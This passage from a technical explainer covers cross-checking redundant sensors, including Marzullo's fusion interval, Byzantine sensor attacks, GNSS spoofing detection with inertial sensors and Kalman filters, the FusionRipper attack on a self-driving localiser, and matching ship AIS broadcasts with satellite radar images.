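- thermometer 2: 19 to 25
- thermometer 3: 20 to 23
- thermometer 4: 24 to 26

The true temperature must lie in at least three ranges, and only the values from 20 to 21 do. Thermometer 4's range does not overlap with these values, so it must be the faulty one.

Now suppose thermometer 4 reads 22 to 24 instead. The values from 20 to 21 still lie in three ranges, but so do the values from 22 to 23. Thermometers 1 and 4 contradict each other, so one of them is wrong, but the readings don't show which. The method reports 20 to 23, which is certain to contain the true temperature but is three times as wide. Four channels are therefore not always enough to identify a single faulty one.

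*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that the answer always contains the true value if no more than f sensors are wrong. Rushby also describes a practical drawback, which is that the answer can jump. As thermometer 4's range slides downwards, the answer changes from 20–21 to 20–23 the instant the range's lower end touches 23. Such a jump could jolt the controls of a machine that acts on the answer. An alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier runs from the second-highest lower limit to the second-lowest upper limit when one sensor may be wrong. It gives 20–23 before and after that point, so it avoids the jump but is less precise from the start.

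The precision of Marzullo's answer depends on the share of sensors that are false. If fewer than a third are false, the answer is never wider than the widest range reported by a correct sensor. If between a third and a half are false, a false sensor that reports a very wide range can make the answer equally wide. If half or more are false, the answer can be wider than any sensor's range.

Marzullo assumed that the sensors fail independently, and the method gives no warning if more of them are faulty than the designer allowed for. Suppose the true temperature is 20.5 and a forger makes thermometers 3 and 4 both report 22 to 24. Thermometer 2 is sound, but its range is wide enough to include those values too. Because three ranges contain the values from 22 to 24, the method reports a false temperature and identifies thermometer 1, which is sound, as faulty.

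### Sensors that measure different things

Marzullo's thermometers all measure one quantity, but the sensors in a vehicle or a power plant usually measure several, linked by a mathematical model of how the system behaves. The system's state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its position and speed. Suppose an attacker controls up to k sensors and can make them report anything. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), the exact state can be recovered if and only if the readings would still determine it after any 2k sensors were removed.

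The number is 2k because two explanations may fit the same readings, each with a different set of up to k wrong sensors and its own implied state. The remaining sensors are sound under both explanations, so their readings fit both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

The false sensors can be identified only if the attacker controls fewer than half of all the sensors. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) illustrates this limit with an attack on exactly half. The false half can report readings that fit a different state perfectly, so nothing in the data distinguishes it from the true half.

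A majority of sound sensors is necessary but not always sufficient. Take a tank with four temperature sensors and one level sensor, where temperature and level don't affect each other. An attacker who controls only the level sensor can report any level without contradicting the other readings. Checking a large system for such weak points takes a lot of work, because the check must cover every possible combination of removed sensors. For 20 sensors with five of them attacked, there are 184,756 combinations.

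The same reasoning shows that detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If the readings still determine the state after any k sensors are removed, an attacker who controls k sensors can't misrepresent the state without contradicting the others. Two sensors that measure the same thing can therefore expose one false reading, but correcting it takes three. Knowing the true state also reveals where the attack is. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) proves that, for linear systems, the conditions for recovering the state and for identifying the attack are the same.

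These results assume an exact linear model and noiseless measurements, but they allow the attacked sensors to collude, as *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) specifies. With noise, an attacker can hide small falsifications within the sensors' normal error.

### Why an attacker may do better by sometimes telling the truth

In many networks, sensors send only yes or no verdicts to a central computer, the fusion centre, which combines them. Researchers call a sensor Byzantine if an attacker controls what it sends. The simplest attack is to invert every verdict. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) calculates how many sensors an attacker must control to make the network useless.

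A network is informative because alarms are more common when the event is real than when it is not. If the attacker inverts the verdicts from a share α of the sensors, the gap between the two becomes

(1 − 2α) × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Inverting a quarter of the sensors halves the gap, and inverting half of them reduces it to zero, so the fusion centre can do no better than rely on the prior odds. This calculation assumes that all sensors are equally good, that their honest errors are conditionally independent and that the centre doesn't know which sensors are false. *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies radios that pool their measurements to find free frequencies, and also finds that the damage depends mainly on the share of false reports and less on radio conditions.

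A fusion centre can often identify which sensors are sending false reports by comparing many verdicts over time, so an attacker does better to invert a sensor's reports at random than to invert all of them. Suppose a sensor is right 90% of the time. If the attacker inverts every report, the reports are wrong 90% of the time, and the centre can invert them back once the sensor has been identified. If the attacker inverts a random half of the reports, they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and carry no information that the centre could recover.

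Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines*, simulated this contest with 20 sensors, each right 90% of the time. The centre used an extended form of the Chair-Varshney rule, made decisions in batches of four, and knew that exactly six sensors were false, but not which six. When the attacker inverted every report from those six and the centre expected it, about 5 decisions in a million were wrong. When the attacker inverted half of those reports at random, about 380 in a million were wrong.

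Constant inversion was still the best attack when the centre had less chance of finding the false sensors. With nine false sensors out of 20, it made 5.5% of decisions wrong. It was also best when the centre knew only the average number of false sensors, because they might then be in the majority. But when the centre had more evidence, from considering ten decisions together instead of four, the attacker with nine sensors did best by choosing at random between the two tactics, and the error rate fell to 0.16%. A simple majority vote, which keeps no record of which sensors were wrong before, gave the wrong decision 28% of the time when nine sensors used constant inversion.

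### What to do about a disagreement

A system that has found a false channel can exclude it, but it then loses some of the protection that the extra channels provided. After excluding one of three sensors, for example, it can detect the next false reading but can't identify which sensor produced it. If the system excludes a correct channel by mistake, the attacker controls a larger share of the remaining channels.

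If the system cannot tell which channel is wrong, it can fall back on one chosen in advance. IEEE Spectrum's *New Security Technology Detects Malicious Cyberattacks on Drones, Cars, and Robots* describes a demonstration by Mitsubishi Electric in which researchers aimed ultrasound at a small drone's accelerometer. The drone's software detected a sustained difference between the accelerometer and the gyroscope and switched to the gyroscope alone, and the drone landed safely. In a second flight, without the detection software, the researchers attacked both sensors with separate ultrasound signals, and the drone tumbled to the ground.

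The second flight doesn't show whether the software would have saved the drone, because both the attack and the defence had changed. If the software had detected the double attack, it would have had no reliable motion sensor to fall back on. The outcome of the first flight depended on the researchers attacking the accelerometer. If they had attacked only the gyroscope, switching to it would have given them more control over the drone. A fallback channel should therefore be the one hardest to falsify, even if another is more accurate in normal use. It also has to be good enough to finish the task. A gyroscope's small errors build up over time, so it suits a quick landing better than a long flight.

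A third response is to abstain, which means stopping or handing over to a safe backup. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that ran two independently written programs and compared their results. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, a difference between the programs turned the signals red. On the Airbus A310, a difference above a set threshold disconnected the computer control of the slats and flaps after a fixed delay, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. Neither system had to identify the faulty program. But each false disagreement stops trains or removes a function from an aircraft, and a saboteur who can corrupt one channel can cause this at will. A longer delay or a higher threshold prevents some needless stops but gives a real error more time to do harm.

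The last option is to ask a person, as SAC did by telephoning NORAD. This works only if the person has time to investigate and some evidence beyond the two conflicting readings. It also takes a lot of attention. In the original example, with independent errors, A and B disagree in 68,072 of a million cases, and only 140 of those are real. A reviewer would have to examine about 486 disagreements for each real one.

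## Checking satellite navigation against motion sensors

A moving vehicle's navigation computer must accept or reject a satellite position within a fraction of a second, so a person can rarely step in to judge which sensor is wrong. The computer usually compares the position with readings from the vehicle's own motion sensors. This works well against crude forgeries, but a patient attacker can sometimes make the computer accept the forged signal and reject an accurate sensor.

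### How a receiver is spoofed

GPS is one of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Each satellite broadcasts a coded signal that shows when it was sent. A receiver measures how long signals from at least four satellites took to arrive, converts the delays into distances, and calculates its position and clock error. At ground level, the signals are weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise, and the civilian signal format is public. An attacker can therefore broadcast stronger imitations that make the receiver calculate a position the attacker has chosen.

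Spoofing can happen by accident. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, a badly set-up signal simulator made phones within about 10 metres show the wrong date or time (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026, *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*).

An attacker may jam the genuine signals first, so that the receiver loses them and picks up the forged ones when it searches again. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes a subtler method, in which the forged signals match the timing of the genuine ones and gradually overpower them. Cryptographic authentication would stop an attacker from inventing signals, but not from recording genuine ones and rebroadcasting them. According to *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025), the vast majority of receivers do not yet support authentication.

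### Why motion sensors are a suitable second channel

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) combines accelerometers with gyroscopes. From a vehicle's starting position and velocity, a computer can add up the IMU's measurements to calculate the vehicle's current position. The IMU uses no radio signal, so a forged satellite signal does not directly affect it. Sound can disturb the sensors, as it did in the phone and drone experiments, but an attacker would need a second kind of equipment to produce it.

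Errors in a position calculated from IMU readings accumulate. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the calculated position is half a metre off after 10 seconds, 18 metres off after a minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten minutes. Satellite position errors do not grow this way. Navigation systems therefore rely on the IMU for movement over short periods and use the satellites to correct its drift.

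This correction makes the two channels less independent. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* notes that an aircraft's inertial reference system accumulates errors when it receives false GPS positions. If the spoofing lasts long enough, the two channels can end up agreeing on a wrong position.

### How a Kalman filter compares them

Most navigation systems combine satellite navigation and motion sensor data with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the vehicle's state (its position, velocity and orientation) and of how uncertain that estimate is. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found that 14 of 18 papers on multi-sensor localisation at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, still describes it as a common choice.

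The filter alternates between two steps. In the prediction step, it uses the IMU to move the last estimate forward in time:

x = F x̂

P = F P̂ Fᵀ + Q

Here x̂ is the last estimate of the state and x is the prediction. P̂ and P are their covariance matrices, which record how uncertain each one is. F describes how the measured motion changes the state, and Q adds the uncertainty that builds up during the movement.

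The update step begins when a satellite measurement z arrives. The matrix H picks out the parts of the state that the satellites measure, so Hx is the measurement that the filter expects. The innovation is the gap between the two, z − Hx. Some gap is normal, because both the prediction and the measurement contain errors. The covariance of the innovation shows how large a gap to expect:

S = HPHᵀ + R

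The first term is the uncertainty of the prediction, and R is the uncertainty of the measurement. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

K = PHᵀS⁻¹

x̂ = x + K(z − Hx)

P̂ = P − KHP

The Kalman gain, K, is the weight given to the measurement. It increases as the prediction becomes more uncertain and decreases as the measurement becomes more uncertain.

Before the update, many systems run a consistency check called a chi-squared test:

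χ² = (z − Hx)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − Hx)

For a single quantity, the test statistic is the square of the innovation divided by its variance. If it exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841, the filter discards the measurement or gives it less weight. A valid measurement exceeds that threshold 5% of the time, so one GPS reading a second produces about three false rejections a minute. The filter can easily skip that many readings, but an alarm using the same threshold would sound falsely too often to be useful.

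The following example uses position along a single line and a GPS error of 0.4 metres. All errors are standard deviations, so the variance of the GPS reading is 0.4² = 0.16.

| | Confident filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the predicted position | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |
| Variance of the innovation, S | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 | 1.44 + 0.16 = 1.60 |
| Largest offset that passes the test | 0.98 m | 2.5 m |
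| Weight given to GPS | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Shift caused by the largest offset that passes | 0.35 m | 2.2 m |

The wider limit on the right makes sense when nobody is attacking, because a GPS reading a metre from the prediction is no cause for suspicion if the prediction could easily be a metre off. But during an attack, the uncertain filter accepts a larger forgery and also moves further towards it, so the largest forgery that passes does about six times as much damage.

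Even a filter with low uncertainty in its prediction is vulnerable to forged readings that drift slowly. A forged reading 0.9 metres to the right passes the test and moves the estimate 0.32 metres. If no other sensor corrects this, the next forged reading can be 1.2 metres from the true position and still pass, because it is only 0.9 metres from the prediction.

Adding up the innovations over several readings makes a slow drift easier to detect, because random errors tend to cancel while a steady error in one direction builds up. But this takes time. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (Clements, Yoder and Humphreys, 2022) cites an earlier test of this kind that needed 15 seconds to detect a false drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position was 75 metres off. Another test, designed for cars with cheap motion sensors, took three minutes.

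### Using bumps in the road

Clements and colleagues made the comparison much more sensitive by using the carrier wave of the satellite signal. The wave is about 19 centimetres long on the main GPS frequency, and a receiver can measure its phase, or position within one cycle, to within millimetres. This measurement does not include the number of whole cycles between the receiver and the satellite, so the software looks for the whole numbers that fit best. The method also uses a second receiver at a known place nearby, which cancels errors caused by the atmosphere and the satellites' clocks.

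When a car hits a bump, its antenna rises a few centimetres. The accelerometers in its inertial measurement unit (IMU) register the jolt, and the phase of every genuine signal changes to match. Under an open sky, the phase predicted from the IMU agrees with the measured phase to within millimetres. An attacker may know the car's route and speed but cannot predict every bump and small steering movement to within a centimetre, so the forged signals don't match the motion that the IMU measures. Earlier researchers had applied the same idea to aircraft, which gusts of wind move unpredictably.

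The detector adds up, over ten measurements or two seconds, the mismatch that remains after the best fit. Choosing a threshold was difficult because an error of exactly one wavelength looks like no error, which makes the standard chi-squared distribution only approximately right. It was also difficult because signals that bounce off buildings (multipath) produce mismatches without any attack.

The researchers therefore set the threshold using recordings from a car driven around Austin, Texas, taking the highest mismatch that occurred without an attack. They set one threshold for "shallow urban" streets and another for "deep urban" ones, where tall buildings block and reflect more of the signals. These thresholds give no false alarms on the recordings that produced them, but mismatches on other streets might exceed them.

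To simulate an attack, the researchers replaced the satellite measurements with genuine ones shifted in time by 0.05 to 0.15 seconds. This left no trace of the correct signals and kept the measurements consistent with the satellites' positions. They call it a worst case because a real attacker would have to cancel every genuine signal and place a transmitter on the line between the car and each satellite, for example with a fleet of drones.

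The simulated attack began as the car pulled away from a red light on a shallow urban street. The smallest time shift moved the calculated position by half a metre in 10 seconds, and the largest by 2 metres. The researchers compared an industrial-grade IMU with a consumer-grade one.

| Motion sensor | With the shallow urban threshold | With the deep urban threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial grade | Detects all three attacks within 1 second | Misses the subtlest attack |
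| Consumer grade | Detects all three attacks within 2 seconds | Detects only the least subtle attack |

The cheaper sensor is noisier, so the filter's predictions are less certain and a false measurement fits them more easily, as in the right-hand column of the earlier example. The method looks promising on open streets, but the demonstration covers only one departure from a traffic light. The deep urban results come from applying a higher threshold to the same event. In 2022, no passenger car on sale had the kind of positioning software the test requires.

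The detector's reading also jumped after the attack ended. The filter had adjusted to the false measurements, so the true ones looked wrong when they suddenly returned.

### When GPS takes over the filter

Shen and colleagues found a more dangerous version of this effect in the software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system that already carried passengers in robotaxis. Its localiser, the part that works out where the car is, combined an IMU and GPS with LiDAR, a laser scanner whose measurements the software matched to a detailed map. It was accurate to about 5 centimetres. Many engineers expected such a combination to defeat GPS spoofing, because GPS alone could not determine the result.

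The researchers tested this on a four-minute drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California. For each 10-second stretch, they searched for the false GPS positions that would push the estimate furthest off course. In 71% of cases, even these attacks moved the estimate by less than 50 centimetres. A car has to deviate by about 90 centimetres to leave a local road and by 2.4 metres to enter the oncoming lane. On a simulated drive without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate more than 8 centimetres.

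Sensor fusion protected the position estimate most of the time. The first false GPS reading could move the estimate by at most 6 centimetres, and five LiDAR positions arrived to correct it before the next GPS reading.

But in 14% of the stretches on the real drive, the attack caused a deviation of more than 2 metres. The error grew exponentially, and the filter eventually rejected the LiDAR positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

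The one-dimensional example shows how an uncertain filter makes this possible. In the confident filter, the largest forgery that passes the test moves the estimate by 0.35 metres. Five accurate LiDAR readings, each with a stated error of 0.3 metres, then reduce the deviation to about 0.08 metres.

In the uncertain filter, the same tactic moves the estimate by 2.2 metres. The filter also treats the forged reading as new information, so it lowers its stated error from 1.2 metres to 0.38 metres. If the LiDAR is matching the map poorly and reports an error of 1.2 metres, its next reading gets a weight of only 0.09 and pulls the estimate back by 20 centimetres. If the LiDAR has recovered and reports an error of 0.3 metres, the filter rejects its reading entirely, even though it is correct, because it is 2.2 metres from the estimate and the limit has shrunk to 0.95 metres.

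This example leaves out velocity, which a real filter also estimates and an attacker can distort, but it fits the researchers' statistical analysis. Take-overs were strongly associated with high uncertainty in the filter at the start of the attack and in the LiDAR during it, but not with the IMU's measurements. Both kinds of uncertainty came from ordinary noise and imperfect map matching. The attacker does not cause them and cannot observe them directly, so the attack depends on waiting for a period when uncertainty is high.

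Shen and colleagues built such an attack, called FusionRipper. They assumed that the attacker can follow the car, forge its GPS position and track its true position closely. They tested the attack on six recorded drives, allowing up to two minutes for each attempt. On every drive, it shifted the position estimate far enough to send a car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attempts took under 35 seconds on average.

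These figures use the settings that worked best for each drive, which an attacker would not know beforehand. With settings chosen from other drives, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. Forging positions at random against Apollo had success rates of only 3.7% and 0.2% on the Sunnyvale drive.

The attack often succeeds, despite weak results in most 10-second stretches, because the attacker can wait for one good opportunity. On the Sunnyvale drive, 24% of the stretches allowed a deviation large enough to leave a local road. Two minutes contain 12 such stretches, and if the stretches were independent, at least one would be vulnerable 96% of the time. This is only a rough calculation, because vulnerable stretches probably come in clusters.

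In a simulator that ran the whole Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one test and a stop sign in another. The researchers did not attack any real cars. Five of the six recorded drives had no suitable map for the LiDAR, so the researchers substituted perfect positions, which should have made the attack harder. Apollo's was the only production-grade localiser available to them, and they could not say whether other companies' cars had the same weakness. Two other public filters were even easier to defeat, but they were accurate only to 1–2 metres, which is too imprecise for a self-driving car.

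### Dominant sensors and attackers who adapt

The weakness extends beyond GPS. *SoK*, a survey of hardware attacks on sensors by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), links it to work by Nashimoto and colleagues on devices that estimate tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. In those devices, falsifying a single sensor could corrupt the combined estimate if that sensor largely determined it.

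The number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to security. Three sensors offer little protection when one of them has 90% of the weight. A designer could limit the weight of any one sensor, but this would also cause trouble in ordinary use, because LiDAR works badly in rain and fog, and GPS may then be the only good source of position.

An attacker can also try to keep every forged reading within the limits of the inertial check. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, Jung and Yoon (2025) report a bench test in which an attacker with physical access to the vehicle stayed well below the alarm threshold of a common drone autopilot. They sent the false positions over a data link instead of forging satellite signals, so the result does not show that the whole attack would work over the air. They also tested the attack against a position check, which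 is much less sensitive than the carrier-phase test in Austin.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) also addresses skilled attackers, who can keep the numerical gap between satellite and motion-sensor data small by making a false route consistent with the car's real movements and the road network. The paper proposes comparing behaviour instead of measuring that gap. For example, if the satellite positions imply that the car is turning, an AI model that interprets images checks whether the camera and vehicle sensors show a turn.

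### Adding a position that does not drift

The IMU can reveal a sudden false movement, but its position errors accumulate, so it can't confirm where the vehicle is for long. A device can also estimate its position from the strength of signals from Wi-Fi access points and mobile phone masts. Engineers call these "signals of opportunity" because they exist for another purpose. The resulting positions are less precise than GPS, but their errors don't accumulate.

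Phones already have the hardware for both comparisons. Argo and colleagues describe a test that ran an innovation check on data from three phones. It reliably detected strong spoofing signals, but the innovations also increased when satellite signals were weak or bounced off buildings, which made false alarms hard to avoid. The normal range also differed between the phones because they had different sensors. Android had no built-in protection against GNSS spoofing when the survey appeared in 2026, although apps can read the measurements needed for such a check.

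*GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) combines network positions with motion sensor data. Its program fits a smooth path through the most recent positions, requiring the path to agree with the measured speed and acceleration. It then estimates the path's uncertainty and checks whether the GPS position is an outlier. It removes suspicious GPS positions before fitting the next path. An ordinary Kalman filter keeps using forged positions in its estimates until it detects them, which helps explain why the Kalman filter in the paper's comparison detected fewer attacks.

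The program detected 88% of forged positions in data from Shen and colleagues' attack with a false alarm rate of 5%, and about 99% with a rate of 10%. The test used simulated network positions, but the masts and access points were at real locations. The researchers counted a position as forged only if it was more than 10 metres from the true one. A car under the same attack would leave a local road after deviating by about 90 centimetres, so the results give little indication of whether a warning would come in time.

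The program did worse on phones in the field. Liu and Papadimitratos drove four Android models through real spoofing signals at Jammertest 2024, an organised trial in a Norwegian village. With network positions alone, the detection rate was 36% at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 54% at 15%. Adding the motion sensors improved detection by up to 32%. Network positions depend on local infrastructure, and the village had few masts and access points, so they were sparse and sometimes missing for long periods.

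This method assumes that the Wi-Fi and mobile signals are genuine, but an attacker can replay those too or set up a false access point. An earlier paper, *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2024), does not assume this. It builds on receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which a receiver compares positions calculated from different subsets of satellites. Standard RAIM needs at least five satellites to detect one false signal and six to identify it.

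The extended version also calculates positions from subsets of Wi-Fi and mobile signals, smooths them using the motion sensors, and compares the results with the GPS position. It can detect even a coordinated attack if enough of the subsets contain only genuine signals. As with Marzullo's thermometers, the extra sources help only while the attacker controls a limited share of them.

### Detectors that need no trusted reference

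A receiver can also look for signs of forgery in the satellite signals themselves. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, so each takes its own path to the receiver. A simple spoofer sends all its imitations from one antenna. Argo and colleagues explain that these signals share a single path, so their strengths rise and fall together more than those of genuine signals do. A phone can measure this without special hardware and use it to identify which signals are false.

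*C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* similarly uses only the signal strengths that standard receivers report, along with data about the satellites. Its method looks for strengths that do not fit the geometry of real satellites, and is meant for small aircraft whose owners cannot afford special antennas.

In 2026 Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States presented a portable detector for lorries. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks*, it works while the vehicle is moving, needs no trusted reference source, and can distinguish forged signals from genuine ones of equal strength. It also works when an attacker has replaced only some of the satellite signals. The announcement includes no detection or false alarm rates, so the detector's performance is hard to compare with that of the other methods.

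These detectors don't use a motion estimate, so an attacker can't weaken them by slowly corrupting that estimate. But they examine only one channel, and a more elaborate forgery can remove the signs they detect. For example, an attacker with a separate transmitter in the direction of each satellite, as in the worst case that Clements and colleagues simulated, would not send every signal along the same path. To pass a check against motion sensors, the forged signals would still have to match the vehicle's movement over every bump in the road.

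## Checking a broadcast identity against radar and satellite images

A coastguard cannot access a ship's motion sensors, and locates most ships from their broadcasts. Ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which transmits an identity number, position, course and speed every few seconds or minutes. Aircraft have a similar system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B).

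Each ship reports its own identity through AIS, which was designed to prevent collisions. A captain trying to avoid a collision has no reason to lie. But governments and researchers now also use AIS to look for illegal fishing and sanctions-breaking, which gives captains involved in either a motive to broadcast a false identity.

An honest captain can also broadcast a false position if the ship's GPS receiver is wrong, because the AIS transponder takes its position from that receiver. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, Humphreys, a co-author of the carrier-phase test in Austin, says that experienced crews notice when their screens put them on land and can then navigate by radar and binoculars. He worries more that each ship's AIS broadcasts its false position to other ships.

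Satellites provide a second source of data for checking a ship's broadcast identity. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. A metal hull shows up brightly against the sea. The image shows a ship's position and approximate length, but not its name.

### Matching two lists

The first step is to find the ships in the image. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) compared each pixel with a ring of sea around it and flagged pixels that exceeded the ring's average brightness by at least 14 to 24 standard deviations, depending on the satellite and period. A neural network then removed false detections and estimated each object's length.

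Next, the software predicts where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite took the image, because the nearest AIS message may have been sent minutes or hours earlier or later. Extending the ship's last course in a straight line works badly over long gaps. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, instead used about 10 billion past AIS positions to map where ships go. They made 1,296 maps, one for each combination of six ship types, six speeds and 36 time gaps. One map, for example, shows where tugs travelling at 10 knots tend to be ten minutes later.

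The software then pairs predicted positions with radar echoes. Skylight, a free monitoring service run by the Allen Institute for AI, picks the set of pairs with the smallest total distance (Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, 2023, *Satellite Imagery and AI*). Kroodsma and colleagues accept the most probable pair first, remove its two members from the lists and repeat.

Suppose an image shows four echoes, and four ships broadcast their positions within a few minutes of it. The table gives the distance in kilometres from each ship's predicted position to each echo.

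| | Echo 1 | Echo 2 | Echo 3 | Echo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alma* | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| *Bella* | 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 11 |
| *Cora* | 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 13 |
| *Dora* | 27 | 18 | 18 | 14 |

*Alma* clearly matches echo 1. The set of pairs with the smallest total distance, 15.8 kilometres, also matches *Bella* with echo 3, *Cora* with echo 2 and *Dora* with echo 4. But *Dora* gets echo 4 only because no other echo is left, and no ship travels the 14 kilometres between them in a few minutes. The software should reject that pair, which leaves *Dora*'s broadcast and the ship at echo 4 unmatched.

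The matches for *Bella* and *Cora* are ambiguous because swapping their echoes adds only 100 metres to the total distance, which a ship at 10 knots covers in 20 seconds. Accepting the closest pair first would give the swapped result, with *Bella* at echo 2. If *Bella* is 180 metres long and *Cora* 30, and echo 2 looks about 170 metres long and echo 3 about 40, the swapped result is almost certainly correct. Without such evidence, the software should report the ambiguity instead of forcing a match, as Sharma (2026) recommends in *Dark VesselNet*.

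How far apart a ship and an echo can be and still count as a match depends on the age of the last broadcast and on how crowded the sea is. Kroodsma and colleagues derive a rule for accepting a pair:

probability per km² that the ship is at the echo × probability that radar detects it > unexplained echoes per km²

Their Indian Ocean images contained about one unexplained echo per 37,000 square kilometres. If a ship last broadcast hours ago and could be anywhere in an area of 10,000 square kilometres, an echo in that area is still more likely to be that ship than an unknown one. In a strait with one unexplained echo per 100 square kilometres, the same evidence would be far too weak to identify the ship.

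### What the leftovers mean

An unmatched echo or broadcast has several possible explanations, and a false identity may leave nothing unmatched at all.

| What happened | What the comparison finds | Evidence that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The ship is silent | An echo without a broadcast | An AIS track that stops nearby |
| The ship uses a false identity | An echo and a broadcast in the same place | A length that doesn't fit, or one identity number in two places |
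| The ship sends a false position | An echo without a broadcast, and a broadcast elsewhere without an echo | Other ships nearby broadcast correct positions |
| Someone has spoofed an honest ship's GPS | The same as for a false position | Other ships nearby show similar errors |

*Dora* and echo 4 could therefore be two ships, or one ship broadcasting a false position. Radar also can't show whether the captain falsified the position or was deceived about it, because the broadcast is wrong in the same way in both cases.

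Many AIS signals and radar echoes that go unmatched have harmless explanations. Fishing crews attach AIS beacons to their lines to find them again, and in the areas that Kroodsma and colleagues studied, these beacons outnumbered ships several times over. The researchers checked 159 cases of a beacon drifting slowly within an image, and none matched an echo. An unmatched echo may come from a rock, or from a ship whose AIS messages never arrived. Agorku, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* that AIS loses messages in busy ports and on rivers, where transmissions interfere with one another.

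### How much of the traffic is missing

Kroodsma and colleagues tested their method on 24 images of tuna-fishing areas in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Of 493 echoes, 391 matched a broadcasting ship and 102 did not. Only nine matches were ambiguous, which is unsurprising in such open water.

The radar also missed about a quarter of the broadcasting ships, nearly all of them under 60 metres long. It detected over 90% of 60-metre ships but only about 20% of 20-metre ones, so each 20-metre ship it detected represented about five in the area. After correcting for missed ships, the researchers estimated that the 88 unmatched echoes in the Indian Ocean corresponded to 172 silent ships, give or take 30. The correction assumes that silent ships reflect radar as well as broadcasting ships of the same length.

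Paolo and colleagues extended the comparison to most of the world's coastal waters, using radar images from 2017 to 2021 and 53 billion AIS messages. They found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21–30% of other vessels. Radar detected similar numbers of fishing vessels on the European and African sides of the Mediterranean, although European waters appear to have more than ten times as much fishing in AIS data alone.

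These percentages don't measure how many captains switched off their transponders. Many fishing vessels aren't required to carry one, satellites receive AIS poorly in some crowded waters, and some governments restrict data from receivers on land. Most of the untracked cargo ships and tankers in Asia were in areas of poor reception, so they may have been broadcasting normally.

The researchers couldn't check millions of matches by hand, so they estimated that the radar should have detected broadcasting ships 17 million times and set the threshold for accepting a match to produce that many matches. This helps keep the overall share accurate even if some individual pairs are wrong. A neural network predicted which vessels were fishing from their length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port, and was right about 90% of the time. The ranges reflect different assumptions about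 the mix of vessels.

The true share of untracked fishing is probably higher, because the radar missed most vessels under 15 metres and small boats are also the least likely to carry AIS. Radar and AIS therefore both tend to miss small boats, even though they work by different physics.

### Using broadcasts to label radar images

Matched broadcasts can also provide labels for training a machine learning program to identify radar echoes. Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *xView3-SAR* to build a public dataset of 991 radar images covering 43.2 million square kilometres. An automatic detector found objects, and the matching method of Kroodsma and colleagues linked them to AIS records, which supplied the type and length of many ships. Professional labellers separately marked objects in 437 of the images.

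Manual and automatic labelling made up for each other's weaknesses. AIS can't label a ship that isn't broadcasting, and the automatic detector missed objects near the shore. People can find both, but they confuse ships with rocks at this resolution and often can't tell a fishing vessel from a small cargo ship. Of the 243,018 labels, 39.1% came from both sources, 33.4% from people alone and 27.5% from the automatic process alone. The 554 training images had only automatic labels, while the validation and test images combined both kinds. Each label also had a confidence rating based on agreement between the sources.

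More than 2,000 people entered a competition to detect ships in the images. The winning program had an F1 score of 0.77 out of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of reported objects that are real. Within two kilometres of the shore, the score fell to 0.53, because rocks, piers and reflections from land can look like ships.

Cars cause false detections because radar places fast-moving objects in the wrong position. A car on a coastal motorway can appear more than a kilometre away, in the sea. Paolo and colleagues removed about 1% of the detections in their global survey for this reason. They also excluded everything within a kilometre of the shore, where much of the small-boat traffic is.

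### Comparing a ship with its neighbours

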